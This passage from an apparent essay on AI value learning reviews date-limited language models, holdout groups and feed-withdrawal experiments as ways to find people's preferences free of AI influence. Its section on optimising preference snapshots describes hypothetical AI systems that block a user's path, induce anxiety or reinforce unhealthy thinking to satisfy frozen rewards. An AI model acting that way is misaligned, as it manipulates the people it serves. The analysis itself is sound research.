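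ChronoGPT has a more practical purpose. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) wanted to test how well a model could predict share prices from the news, which is meaningless if the model has already been trained on the following day's news. They trained a first model on text from before 2000, then continued training it on later text and saved a copy for each year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added instruction-following versions, also trained only on text from before each cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a newer series that also labels each model with its cutoff year.

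A yearly series is better suited to studying AI influence than a model of 1913, because it includes models from before and after the arrival of ranked feeds and ChatGPT. Researchers could ask the 2015 and 2024 models the same question and compare the answers, but they would have to be careful about what caused any difference. He and colleagues added large amounts of general web text from 2013 on, so a gap between the 2012 and 2014 models could come from the new source even if nobody had changed their mind.

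### How later knowledge gets in

Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on a list of historical events, asking what each event was and when it happened. Correct answers about events after the cutoff indicate a leak. Talkie correctly explained 0.9% of later events, and the leakiest version of TypewriterLM correctly explained 0.6%. Talkie can also say who was US president in 1936.

These rates are low partly because the models do poorly on history in general. When Luo and colleagues required both a correct explanation and the right year, Talkie was correct on 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and the best version of TypewriterLM on only 6.2%. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it also answered no questions about its own period correctly by the same standard.

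Many leaks start with wrong dates in library catalogues. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced it to a periodical that the catalogue had filed under the year of its first issue. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, had the same problem with Polish text from 1800 to 1918. His checks found 13 scans from a collection of modern books still in copyright, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of them. The library had also dated translations by the original work, so eleven volumes of Proust got in although the translation dates from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of his collection.

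Even books that really are old can contain material added by later editors. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, set out to train a model on Chinese text from before 1840 and at first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method dated the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, it began to write the name of the next reign. A second, much cleaner collection still contained a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924. Liu found this material by searching the text, and none of the tests on the finished model detected it.

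Liu also found that the model's knowledge faded gradually. Compared with a modern model, it was worse at predicting accounts of events from about the 1820s on, and worse still with each later decade. The court chronicles in the training text stop in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's until 1856. A model with a cutoff of October 2022 would probably have a similar gap, since people keep writing about a year long after it ends.

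Training a model to hold conversations also introduces AI influence. According to *talkie-1930-13b-it*, the model's page on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, the developers taught Talkie to answer questions with material from old encyclopedias, etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides. They then improved its answers through reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. Luo and colleagues argue that this kind of training inevitably brings in modern habits of language and behaviour. If so, Talkie's conversational answers partly reflect what a present-day AI system rates highly, which is the influence a snapshot is supposed to exclude.

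A leaked fact is easy to recognise. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may also have absorbed social values from after 1913, which are much harder to detect because someone has to elicit particular answers and judge them. Testing a model on dated events won't show whether its view of marriage belongs to 1910 or 1960, and a value learner would rely on the model for that sort of view.

### An experiment with 1930

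Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in the US and UK to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants tried to predict how their model would complete sentences adapted from old opinion polls. The sentences were about moral questions, such as whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paid job when her husband can support the household. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

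The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. The share who thought people value morality less today than a century ago dropped from 61.2% to 40.5% in the Talkie group, and from 53.8% to 50.4% in the GPT-5.5 group. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today.

The result concerns what people today think of the past. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model does not establish what people in 1930 believed. They say that researchers running any experiment of this kind should state what text the model learned from and check the whole system, including the parts added for conversation, for knowledge from after the model's date. Researchers should also report how they chose the answers that participants saw, and how the comparison model differs apart from its date.

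The choice of answers matters because a language model may take different positions when asked the same question repeatedly. Yakura and colleagues sampled many completions from each model, discarded those that were incoherent or hard to understand, and favoured the most common position. These rules are sensible, but others could have led to different answers being used to represent "1930".

Their own comparison has weaknesses too, because Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and ability, and participants knew when they were talking to a historical model. Participants tended to ask it about women's rights, race and homosexuality, topics on which attitudes have changed most, and this may also have lowered their opinion of the period's kindness and honesty. The researchers measured the effect within minutes, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

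Two of their ideas for future work come closer to what a value learner needs. One is to train a model further on a single person's writing up to some date and test it on what she wrote later. Someone could do this with Ana's emails up to 2015, but her later emails would be a misleading test because she was using the feed when she wrote them. A model that correctly captured how she would have developed without the feed would score worse than one that happened to predict the feed's effects. Emails from before 2016 that were held back from training would be a fairer test, though only of how well the model captured the earlier Ana.

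The other idea is to continue training a 1930 model towards 1950 in two versions, one of them on text that leaves out the Second World War. Yakura and colleagues point out that someone would have to write the text for that version, because nearly everything from those years mentions the war. There would also be no historical record to check it against. A model of what 2026 would be like without AI would have both problems.

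### New questions and missing people

Ana's 2015 survey doesn't cover whether a chatbot should remember her conversations, so somebody has to infer her view from her old ones. She may have disliked shops keeping a list of her purchases, which suggests she would want the chatbot to forget, but also liked having a doctor who remembered her, which suggests the opposite. Whoever picks the comparison largely decides the answer, and that person lives in 2026 and has probably used a chatbot.

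Using a historical model doesn't solve this. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) gave TimeCapsuleLLM words whose modern meanings were absent from its training text. Given "computer", it described an enlarged and diseased right lung. They suggest that this reflects the period's associations, since Victorian writers often used "computation" in connection with life insurance and medical statistics. That may be so, or the small model may have produced nonsense. Either way, Victorians had no opinions about modern computers for it to report. A larger model would give a more convincing answer, which could be worse, because a value learner might mistake it for evidence.

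Old text also leaves out most people of its time. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37% of TimeCapsuleLLM's collection, and "he", "him" and "his" appear about five times as often as "she" and "her". Pronouns show who was written about, so they are only a rough guide to whose opinions survive. But Yakura and colleagues also describe historical collections in general as unrepresentative. Writing, publishing and having one's papers preserved were privileges, and each later step, from archiving to scanning, can add to the imbalance.

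Grigorian and Yaghoobian do not correct the imbalance, because a historian wants to see the period's prejudices as they were. A value learner that also left it uncorrected would give members of parliament far more say than their servants, and collecting more of the same text would not help.

Opinion polls can reach people who never publish anything, but the pollsters choose the questions. In 1936, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". Respondents had no way to object to the idea that a husband's income was what mattered.

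### What happens when a system optimises a snapshot

Suppose that a snapshot were accurate, complete and free of any AI influence. A system that acted on it could still do harm.

Carroll and colleagues examine this with the changing-reward model from the section on switching the system off. They note that a common way to build an aligned system is to learn a reward function first and then train the system to maximise it. In their notation, the system solves

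maximise Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where θ₀ is the person's state of mind when the developers recorded her preferences. The same reward function scores every later step, however much she changes. This looks safe, because the system gets no credit for making her easier to please. But it can still gain from keeping her as she was, or from changing her in ways that happen to satisfy the old preferences.

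Keeping a person's preferences as they were is lock-in, as happened to Bob with his conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues describe a gentler case in a video game where a player and a robot cook soup together. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished soups, but each time she puts an onion in a pot, she moves halfway towards enjoying only onions. She could pick up an onion on her way across the kitchen with almost no extra effort and improve the team's score. A robot that maximises her original preferences has a reason to block her path, because once she starts to like onions she will want to spend less time on deliveries.

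A feed using Ana's 2015 answer could behave similarly. It would count every political item beyond the fourth as a loss, including any she found herself. If a story about school budgets would get her interested in politics, hiding it would prevent such losses. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

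The term comes from "value lock-in", which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have used for the danger that advanced AI could fix an entire society's values in place. Carroll and colleagues apply their term to a single person who is kept from changing while she uses a system. They acknowledge that the two could overlap if the system were widespread and people used it for long enough.

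Acting on a frozen preference can also lead a person to abandon it. Derek, for example, dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. A snapshot records his ambition, so it protects him no better than natural drift did. Once he is a poet, he scores every step at −10, for a total of −1,000 after 100 steps, but the assistant's own score, based on the snapshot, is excellent. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the numbers can make the gap between the two scores as large as one likes.

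They give a second example, which they admit is rather implausible but which shows the mechanism more clearly. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always falls one unit short of his target. An assistant can raise the target to three by making him anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, and this scores a perfect 0 against the snapshot. The man now scores it at −5, because he is worried and still short of his target. Before the assistant intervened, his score was −1.

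### Authority or comparison

The moral objection to snapshots is that they block progress. A value learner frozen in 1936 would still act on that year's attitudes toward married women having jobs. In TimeCapsuleLLM, the word "progress" is close to "empire", "conquest" and "dominion". Kocur warns that his Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that scoring everything by a person's initial preferences leaves no room for her to improve on them.

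A snapshot from 2015 would lose much less than one from 1936, but the loss would grow every year. One participant in the experiment with Talkie wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking". The objection holds only if the changes since the snapshot were improvements, but some may have been caused by feeds and chatbots, whose influence the snapshot is meant to exclude. The size of a change isn't enough to tell whether it was an improvement or an effect of that influence.

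A more modest proposal is to use the snapshot for comparison and still defer to people's present judgement. The learner would ask Ana the 2015 question again and find that her answer had risen from 4 to 12. It would then try to find out why, perhaps by showing her the old answer and asking what had changed, rather than cut her back to 4. She might attribute part of the increase to her work as a governor and be surprised by the rest. A snapshot used this way can be incomplete or slightly contaminated, because a mistake leads to an unnecessary question rather than ten years of the wrong news.

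The experiment with Talkie gives this proposal some support. Participants said the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but they were not significantly more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say it had made them reconsider their own values. They could learn from a record of older attitudes without adopting them. But they had only one conversation, with a model whose views many of them found alien, and Ana might give more weight to something she wrote by hand in 2015.

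However, comparing a person's earlier and later answers misses influence that kept them the same. Suppose the feed had kept Ana at 4 political items when the rest of her life would have moved her to 8. Her two answers would match, and the learner would have no change to investigate. Lock-in produces this pattern, so the stable views about AI in *PRISM-X* are less reassuring than they seem. The chatbots people used in between could have helped keep those views in place.

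Even when the answers differ, the two records are not enough to distinguish the 4 items Ana added because of the feed from the 4 she would have added anyway. Distinguishing them requires evidence from people who lived through the same years without the feed.

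## Randomised groups kept away from AI

To learn how a new feed affects people, a company can pick some accounts at random before launch and never give them the feed. Years later, it can ask this holdout group what they want to read and compare their answers with everyone else's. The holdout group has lived through the same years as the feed's users, so its answers include the effects of new jobs, elections and friendships, which a snapshot taken before launch would miss.

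A lottery gives someone who loves politics the same chance of entering the holdout group as someone who hates it. Traits that nobody has thought to measure don't affect the chance either. If the groups are large, they will therefore have roughly the same mix of people. If the feed's users then ask for 12 political items out of 20 and the holdout group asks for 9, the feed is the most likely explanation for the gap.

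The 9 in the opening table, though, is an average for people like Ana in the holdout group. Ana herself can't be in that group because she has used the feed. We supposed that she would want 8 if she had never used it, and we couldn't learn that from any lottery.

A value learner also needs more from random assignment than most experimenters, who want the difference between the groups. It needs the holdout group's own answer, because it will treat that answer as uninfluenced.

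### Her own exposure and everyone else's

Earlier, J(h) stood for a person's judgement after h hours of their own exposure. Other people's exposure matters too, so let J(a, p) be the average judgement of people like Ana, where a is 1 if they use the feed and 0 if they don't, and p is the share of everyone else who uses it. Measuring today's feed users gives J(1, 1), and measuring the holdout group gives J(0, 1). The uninfluenced baseline is J(0, 0), which can't be measured because nobody is in that situation.

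The feed can still change what people in the holdout group want, because their friends and the editors of the newspapers they read use it. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's treatment changes another person's outcome.

Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, worked out how interference distorts experiments on simulated social networks. In the main model, people post more when they see their friends post more, and a new feature makes its users post more still. Let D be the average gain in posting when one person alone has the feature, and G the average gain when everyone has it. If a random share p of people have it, the average gains are:

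- without the feature: p(G − D)
- with the feature: p(G − D) + D

The difference is D, whatever p is, because anything that passes from person to person reaches both groups equally.

Suppose interest in politics spreads in the same way. Someone like Ana would want 5 political items if nobody had the feed. That number would rise by 3 if she alone used it, or by 7 if everyone did.

| Share of other people using the feed | Holdout group wants | Feed users want | Difference |
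|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 100% | 9 | 12 | 3 |

A company in the bottom row would correctly report that using the feed adds 3 items to what a person wants. But a value learner that used the holdout group's 9 as its baseline would remove only 3 of the 7 items the feed has added. If the feed had no effect through other people, 9 would be the right baseline, but the company would see the same 12 and 9, so it can't tell from the two groups' answers which case it is in.

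Running the experiment for longer doesn't help, because in Trencséni's simulations the difference between the groups usually settled almost at once, while the effect of giving everyone the feature kept growing. On networks where people have similar numbers of friends, an experiment measures about half of the full effect if each extra post prompts half a post from friends, and about a tenth if each extra post prompts nine-tenths of a post.

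Trencséni also simulated behaviour that people adopt only after enough of their friends have, such as using a group chat. When few people had the feature, hardly anyone in the control group adopted the behaviour, and the experiment captured almost the whole effect. When the share of people with the feature passed a critical level, nearly everyone adopted the behaviour and the difference between the groups almost vanished. A shrinking gap between a holdout group and everyone else could therefore mean that a system has stopped influencing people, or that its influence has reached the holdout group too.

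### Twitter's control group

Twitter had the best-documented holdout group. In 2016 it began ranking its home timeline, which had previously shown the newest posts first. It kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the old version, and gave accounts created later the same chance of being assigned to it. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, report that this control group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, none of which had ever had a ranked home timeline.

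Huszár and colleagues compared the control group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked version. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets by elected politicians in seven countries between April and mid-August 2020. Amplification of 0% means a party's tweets reached the same proportion of both groups, and 100% means they reached twice as large a proportion of the ranked group as of the control group.

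In Canada, ranking amplified the Liberals' tweets by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In the UK, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. However, individual politicians' amplification was not significantly linked to their party. Both findings can be true because a party's total counts each reader once and therefore depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap.

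All this concerns what people saw. Twitter had nearly 2 million active accounts whose owners had never used its ranked timeline, but Huszár and colleagues didn't ask them about their opinions.

Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that the control group was not isolated, because its members saw what people with personalised timelines chose to share. They expect this to have made the groups more alike, so the true effects are probably larger than their figures. In the notation above, p was about 0.99. Control users also received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow, so the researchers say it would be incorrect to describe them as having had no algorithmic recommendations.

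They also admit that Twitter had used differences between the groups to improve its ranking. Twitter routinely tested its ranking models' predictions on control users and used the results when deciding what to launch, though it didn't train the models on those users' data. The experiment was therefore changing the system it was meant to measure. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem in temporary trials, where users' responses enter the recommender's training data and can change the feed after the trial ends.

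A value learner would create such a loop deliberately. It would treat the holdout group's answers as authoritative and adjust everyone else's feeds to match them. Those people would then talk to the holdout group, whose next answers would partly reflect what the learner had done. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the learning would be influenceable, even though the learner never showed the holdout group any posts.

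### What companies hold back now

Twitter, now called X, appears to have published nothing more about its control group. Facebook kept a different kind of holdout group for longer. From 2013, it randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to see no ads in their news feeds. It assigned them when they joined, so they had never seen an ad there. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* gives June 2025 as the trial's end date.

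In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in 2022, some who saw ads and some who didn't. They offered people money to give up Facebook for a month and estimated the amount at which half would accept. That amount was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

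So a company can maintain a holdout group for nine years and then ask its members for a judgement. But those members still had Facebook's personalised feed, just without the ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that their comparison measures only the effect of removing ads for a single user. If nobody saw ads, the products on sale, their prices and the content on Facebook could all change.

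*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. Some subscribers received every improvement Netflix made to its recommendations during the test, while the control group kept the version from before it. This is a sensible way to find out whether two months of engineering helped, but it doesn't give a value learner an uninfluenced baseline, because both groups used a recommender and differed only slightly in how much it influenced them.

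Outside researchers have had to build their own comparisons. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid nearly 5,000 Americans to use either X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Unlike Huszár and colleagues, they measured opinions. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. (The next section covers people who switched the other way.)

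They also found that a newest-first feed may still reflect the ranking's influence. People who tried the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their newest-first feeds. These feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

Other recent studies examine the feeds themselves. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) again found that ranking favoured right-leaning accounts after Elon Musk bought Twitter. It suggests that these accounts may have benefited from posting more agitating material and getting Musk's attention, rather than from their politics. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had AI agents run 1,120 accounts on X around the 2024 US election. The ranked feed showed these accounts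 more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the newest-first feed did. This kind of audit doesn't need X's cooperation, but it can't show how either feed affects a person's judgement.

Comparing individuals can also miss changes in a network as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulated Italian Twitter and measured how separate the audiences of politicians and news outlets were. Giving everyone a newest-first feed reduced that separation in every run, and giving it to a random 10% of users did so in 86% of runs. This can happen without anyone's opinions changing, so a survey of two groups could miss it.

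### When people refuse to go without

A holdout group also needs people who will go without the system. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had trouble with this while studying software developers. In an earlier study, it let developers choose their own tasks and then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. In August 2025 it began again with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, who supplied more than 800 tasks.

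Some developers declined to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI.

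| Study and developers | Change in time per task when METR allowed AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the newer tools probably save more time than these figures suggest, because the tasks that AI would speed up most never entered the study. Some developers also worked on other things while AI agents ran, which made their hours hard to count. METR concludes that its data are only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

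METR has considered several remedies. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't hold any back. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also ease that problem, but more developers would refuse to join and the estimates would be less precise. METR is also considering surveys, records of real work and tests of AI agents working alone, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

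METR measured working time, so its experience bears on values only by analogy. The people who refuse to join a holdout group may be those whose judgement AI has changed most. Suppose that, of 100 people, a feed raised the number of political items 60 of them want from 11 to 12, and the number the other 40 want from 6 to 12. Without the feed, the 100 people would want 9 on average. If half of those 40 refused to join a holdout group, the remaining 80 people would average 9.75. If all 40 refused, the baseline would be 11, close to the influenced answer of 12, and the feed would appear almost harmless.

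The analogy with METR's study may not hold. The developers in that study withheld tasks because they expected AI to save time on them, so METR could tell which way its estimate was biased. But a person might refuse to give up a chatbot because it writes her letters, even if it has never changed her mind about anything. Losing people like her might hardly affect the baseline. Researchers can't check, because they don't know what the people who refused would have thought without AI.

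### Randomising whole networks

The usual repair for interference is to randomise people in clusters. If the holdout group consists of whole circles of friends, fewer of its members' contacts use the system. Let φ be the share of a person's contacts who belong to her own cluster, and s the strength of influence between people. Trencséni estimates the share of the full effect that an experiment captures as

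(1 − s) / (1 − sφ)

In the earlier example, the experiment without clustering captured 3 of the 7 items, so s is 4/7. The next table keeps that value and covers the case where everyone outside the holdout clusters uses the feed.

| Share of contacts inside the cluster | Effect the experiment finds | Holdout group wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 45% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 5.0 |

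The answer approaches the true baseline of 5 only when clusters are nearly sealed, which real clusters are not. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, divided about 370 million users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou into 73,340 clusters. Only 44.7% of the videos that people shared went to someone in the same cluster. In their experiment, about 90% of shares among users in the two test groups stayed within the sender's group, but this figure excludes shares with anyone outside both groups, and nearly all users are outside a small holdout group.

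Randomising by cluster can greatly change the measured effect, even when people still interact across clusters. Kuaishou ran two parallel experiments on the same changes, which encouraged people to share more. Sharing rose by 7.8% in the experiment that randomised individuals and by 26.6% in the one that randomised clusters. Min and colleagues attribute the gap to interference, because a person who receives a video often sends one back.

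Randomising by cluster makes estimates less precise, because people in the same cluster resemble each other and each cluster counts as roughly one independent observation. Kuaishou's cluster experiment initially estimated a 0.17% improvement on one measure of whether users returned to the app, with an interval from −0.32% to 0.66%. Min and colleagues narrowed the interval to between 0.001% and 0.244% by adjusting for users' earlier behaviour. A similar adjustment for people's values would need a record of those values from before they encountered the system.

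*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), which describes methods used at LinkedIn, found that discarding the leakiest clusters removes too many users and does little to reduce the leakage. Trencséni writes that on networks dominated by a few very popular accounts, large clusters can increase the overall error.

Less AI influence might reach a whole town than a circle of online friends, but the town's residents would still watch national television and live under national laws. If AI influences people partly through such channels, researchers would have to randomise whole countries, and there are too few countries for random assignment to even out their differences. A town without AI for ten years might also lose employers and young people. Its residents' views would then reflect those losses as well as the absence of AI.

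Researchers can also estimate the full effect without sealing anyone off. In Trencséni's main model, the population's average behaviour rises in a straight line with the share of people who have the feature. In the example, the average would be 5.7 items when 10% of people use the feed and 11.3 when 90% do. Extending the line to 0% gives 5 items. But the measurement at 10% has to come from the early days of the feed, and people's interest in politics may have changed since then for other reasons. In the simulations, even a small change of this kind made the estimate badly wrong.

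### Pay, and people who already abstain

Higher pay could reduce refusals. METR paid $150 an hour in its first study and $50 in its second, and it thinks the cut contributed to the problem. The Facebook survey gives some idea of what a large paid group would involve. If a company offered everyone the median price of about $31 a month, the half of users who value Facebook most would turn it down. Some people who accept will also drop out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues emailed 381 people a real offer of payment for deactivating their accounts for a month. Of these, 170 accepted, though some of those who didn't may never have seen the email, and 113 lasted the month.

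Gauthier and colleagues asked much less of their participants and had better results. About 85% of participants said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Those who had to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7% compared with 20.9%). But X could have changed its ranking during those seven weeks without telling the researchers, and more such changes would occur during a longer study.

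People who avoid AI by choice cost nothing to recruit. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) uses such people to study how a social media feed affects its users' writing. It compares people who started using the feed with people who never did, after matching them on characteristics recorded beforehand. The method's weakness is that it cannot match people on characteristics nobody recorded.

Gauthier and colleagues show how people who abstain can differ from those who don't. Before their experiment, 24% of participants had already chosen X's newest-first feed. These people were older than the rest, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and used X more for serious news. Researchers can adjust for these differences, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the same people may also have a stronger desire for control, which nobody measured. This matters even more for a value learner, because someone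 who avoids chatbots on principle may hold unusual values for the same reason. If so, her answers would reflect those values as well as the absence of AI, and would be a poor guide to everyone's uninfluenced judgement. Abstainers also live among users, so their answers would be closer to J(0, 1) than to J(0, 0).

### Withholding something useful

Facebook avoided refusals by not telling people that they were in its no-ads group, according to Collis's slides about the study, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. No institutional review board examined the study. Few people would complain about missing some ads, but secretly denying someone a tool that could help her find work, for ten years, would be much harder to defend. If the company tells people and lets them leave, those who expect to gain most from the tool will probably leave first, and the remaining group will no longer be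 a random sample.

Withholding a system is easier to justify when it is unclear whether it benefits people, as with ranked feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users posts from their ranked and newest-first timelines (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen, so a control group like Twitter's may have lost little. METR's developers, by contrast, already believed they would lose many hours without AI.

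A company that can't serve everyone at launch could hold a lottery for early access, which seems fair because some people have to wait anyway. The people still waiting would form a holdout group, but only until the queue cleared. Trials of newer AI products can also be very short. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites a two-week, 1,000-person experiment by Agarwal and Sen on Google's AI summaries.

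New questions are a problem for these groups, as they were for snapshots. People who had willingly gone without chatbots for years would have little basis for deciding how a chatbot should behave.

The lottery also has to take place before people are exposed. A company could still hold one for a product it launches next year, but most of the people it selected would already have used today's feeds and chatbots. Researchers would have to take those systems away to find out what these people would think without them.

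## Withdrawing AI and letting people deliberate

People who already use AI can stop using it and deliberate before they state their preferences. For example, an organiser could take away Ana's feed and chatbot, give her time, good information and other people to argue with, and then ask how many political items she wants. In the opening table, she says 10. Because Ana herself answers in the present, nobody has to simulate her preferences or rely on what she wrote in 2015.

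Organisers choose a panel, remove AI, supply briefing material and time, let people discuss the question, and record what they conclude. Apart from the removal of AI, this is deliberative polling, a method that the Stanford researcher James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. It is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it properly.

### A weekend in Dallas

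*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a poll that brought 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. The survey organisation NORC recruited these participants as a random sample designed to resemble American voters, along with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions but didn't attend. Both groups began by rating 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The participants then received a booklet, checked by experts with opposing views, with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal.

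From Thursday to Sunday, groups of about 13 people alternated between 90-minute discussions and sessions in which they questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. The moderators had learned not to hint at their own views. Nobody voted or tried to reach agreement, and at the end each person filled in the questionnaire again in private. The table gives average ratings for four of the proposals.

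| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.30 | 2.39 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 | 6.11 | 8.74 | 9.25 |
| Give more visas to low-skilled workers | 4.52 | 6.38 | 7.28 | 8.17 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 2.96 | 8.1 | 7.94 |

The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while the control group's views hardly changed. The parties moved closer on all the immigration proposals that had sharply divided them, but not on the Green New Deal.

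Fishkin and colleagues had expected this kind of movement because they think partisans form their views from one-sided arguments, partly because social media algorithms show people what they already like. If so, deliberation can correct influence that works by hiding arguments. Ana's feed may have influenced her differently, by showing her politics all day for years until 12 items felt normal. Hearing a good case for 8 might not change that feeling.

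The organisers in Dallas wanted to measure informed opinion rather than opinion without AI. Their poll shows how much deliberation can change people's opinions, but evidence on what happens when people lose access to an AI system comes from other experiments.

### Switching the feed off

As the previous section described, people who switched from X's newest-first feed to its ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events. Gauthier and colleagues also paid users of the ranked feed to switch to newest-first. The table shows how each switch changed people's answers and behaviour after about seven weeks, in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

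| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

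Every change in the "on" column is statistically significant, and none in the "off" column is. The switching-off part of the experiment had about three times as many participants, so it would probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the ranked feed led people who started using it to follow conservative activists. People who turned the ranking off kept following the accounts they had already found, so the ranking could still affect what they saw.

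However, the two halves of the experiment involved different people, and those who had already chosen the newest-first feed may have reacted differently to the same posts. Some attitudes didn't move in either direction, including which party people supported and how much they disliked the other party.

An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram tested only the switch away from ranked feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users to newest-first feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

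It would be easy to conclude that Meta's ranking had no influence on those attitudes. But write W(h, t) for a person's judgement after h hours of exposure followed by t weeks without the system. An experiment that takes the system away measures

J(h) − W(h, t)

where J(h) is again her judgement if she keeps using it. Suppose this comes to zero for Ana because she wants 12 items whether or not she gives up the feed for a few weeks. The feed may never have influenced her, in which case J(0) is also 12. Or it may have moved her from 8 to 12 and the change may have lasted. The X experiment makes lasting influence more plausible because it found an effect when people switched the ranking on, though on a different platform three years later.

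### Leaving the platform altogether

Deactivating an account removes the posts people chose to follow as well as the ranking. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people became less politically polarised, a little happier and less informed about the news than people who kept their accounts, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment.

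Gauthier and colleagues cite a second deactivation study, from the 2020 election, in which leaving Facebook reduced reported votes for Trump relative to votes for his opponent. The effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

So withdrawal can change political views if it removes enough, but that doesn't establish whether it restores earlier views. Allcott and colleagues compared people who left Facebook with people who stayed, which can't show what someone who had never joined would think. The people who left also filled the time with other activities, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Those activities may have changed their views as much as the absence of Facebook did.

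Ana's feed has affected more than which accounts she follows. She may have met friends through it, subscribed to a political newsletter because of it and picked up arguments from it that she now thinks of as her own. She would still have all of these after a month without the feed.

### What happens after people go home

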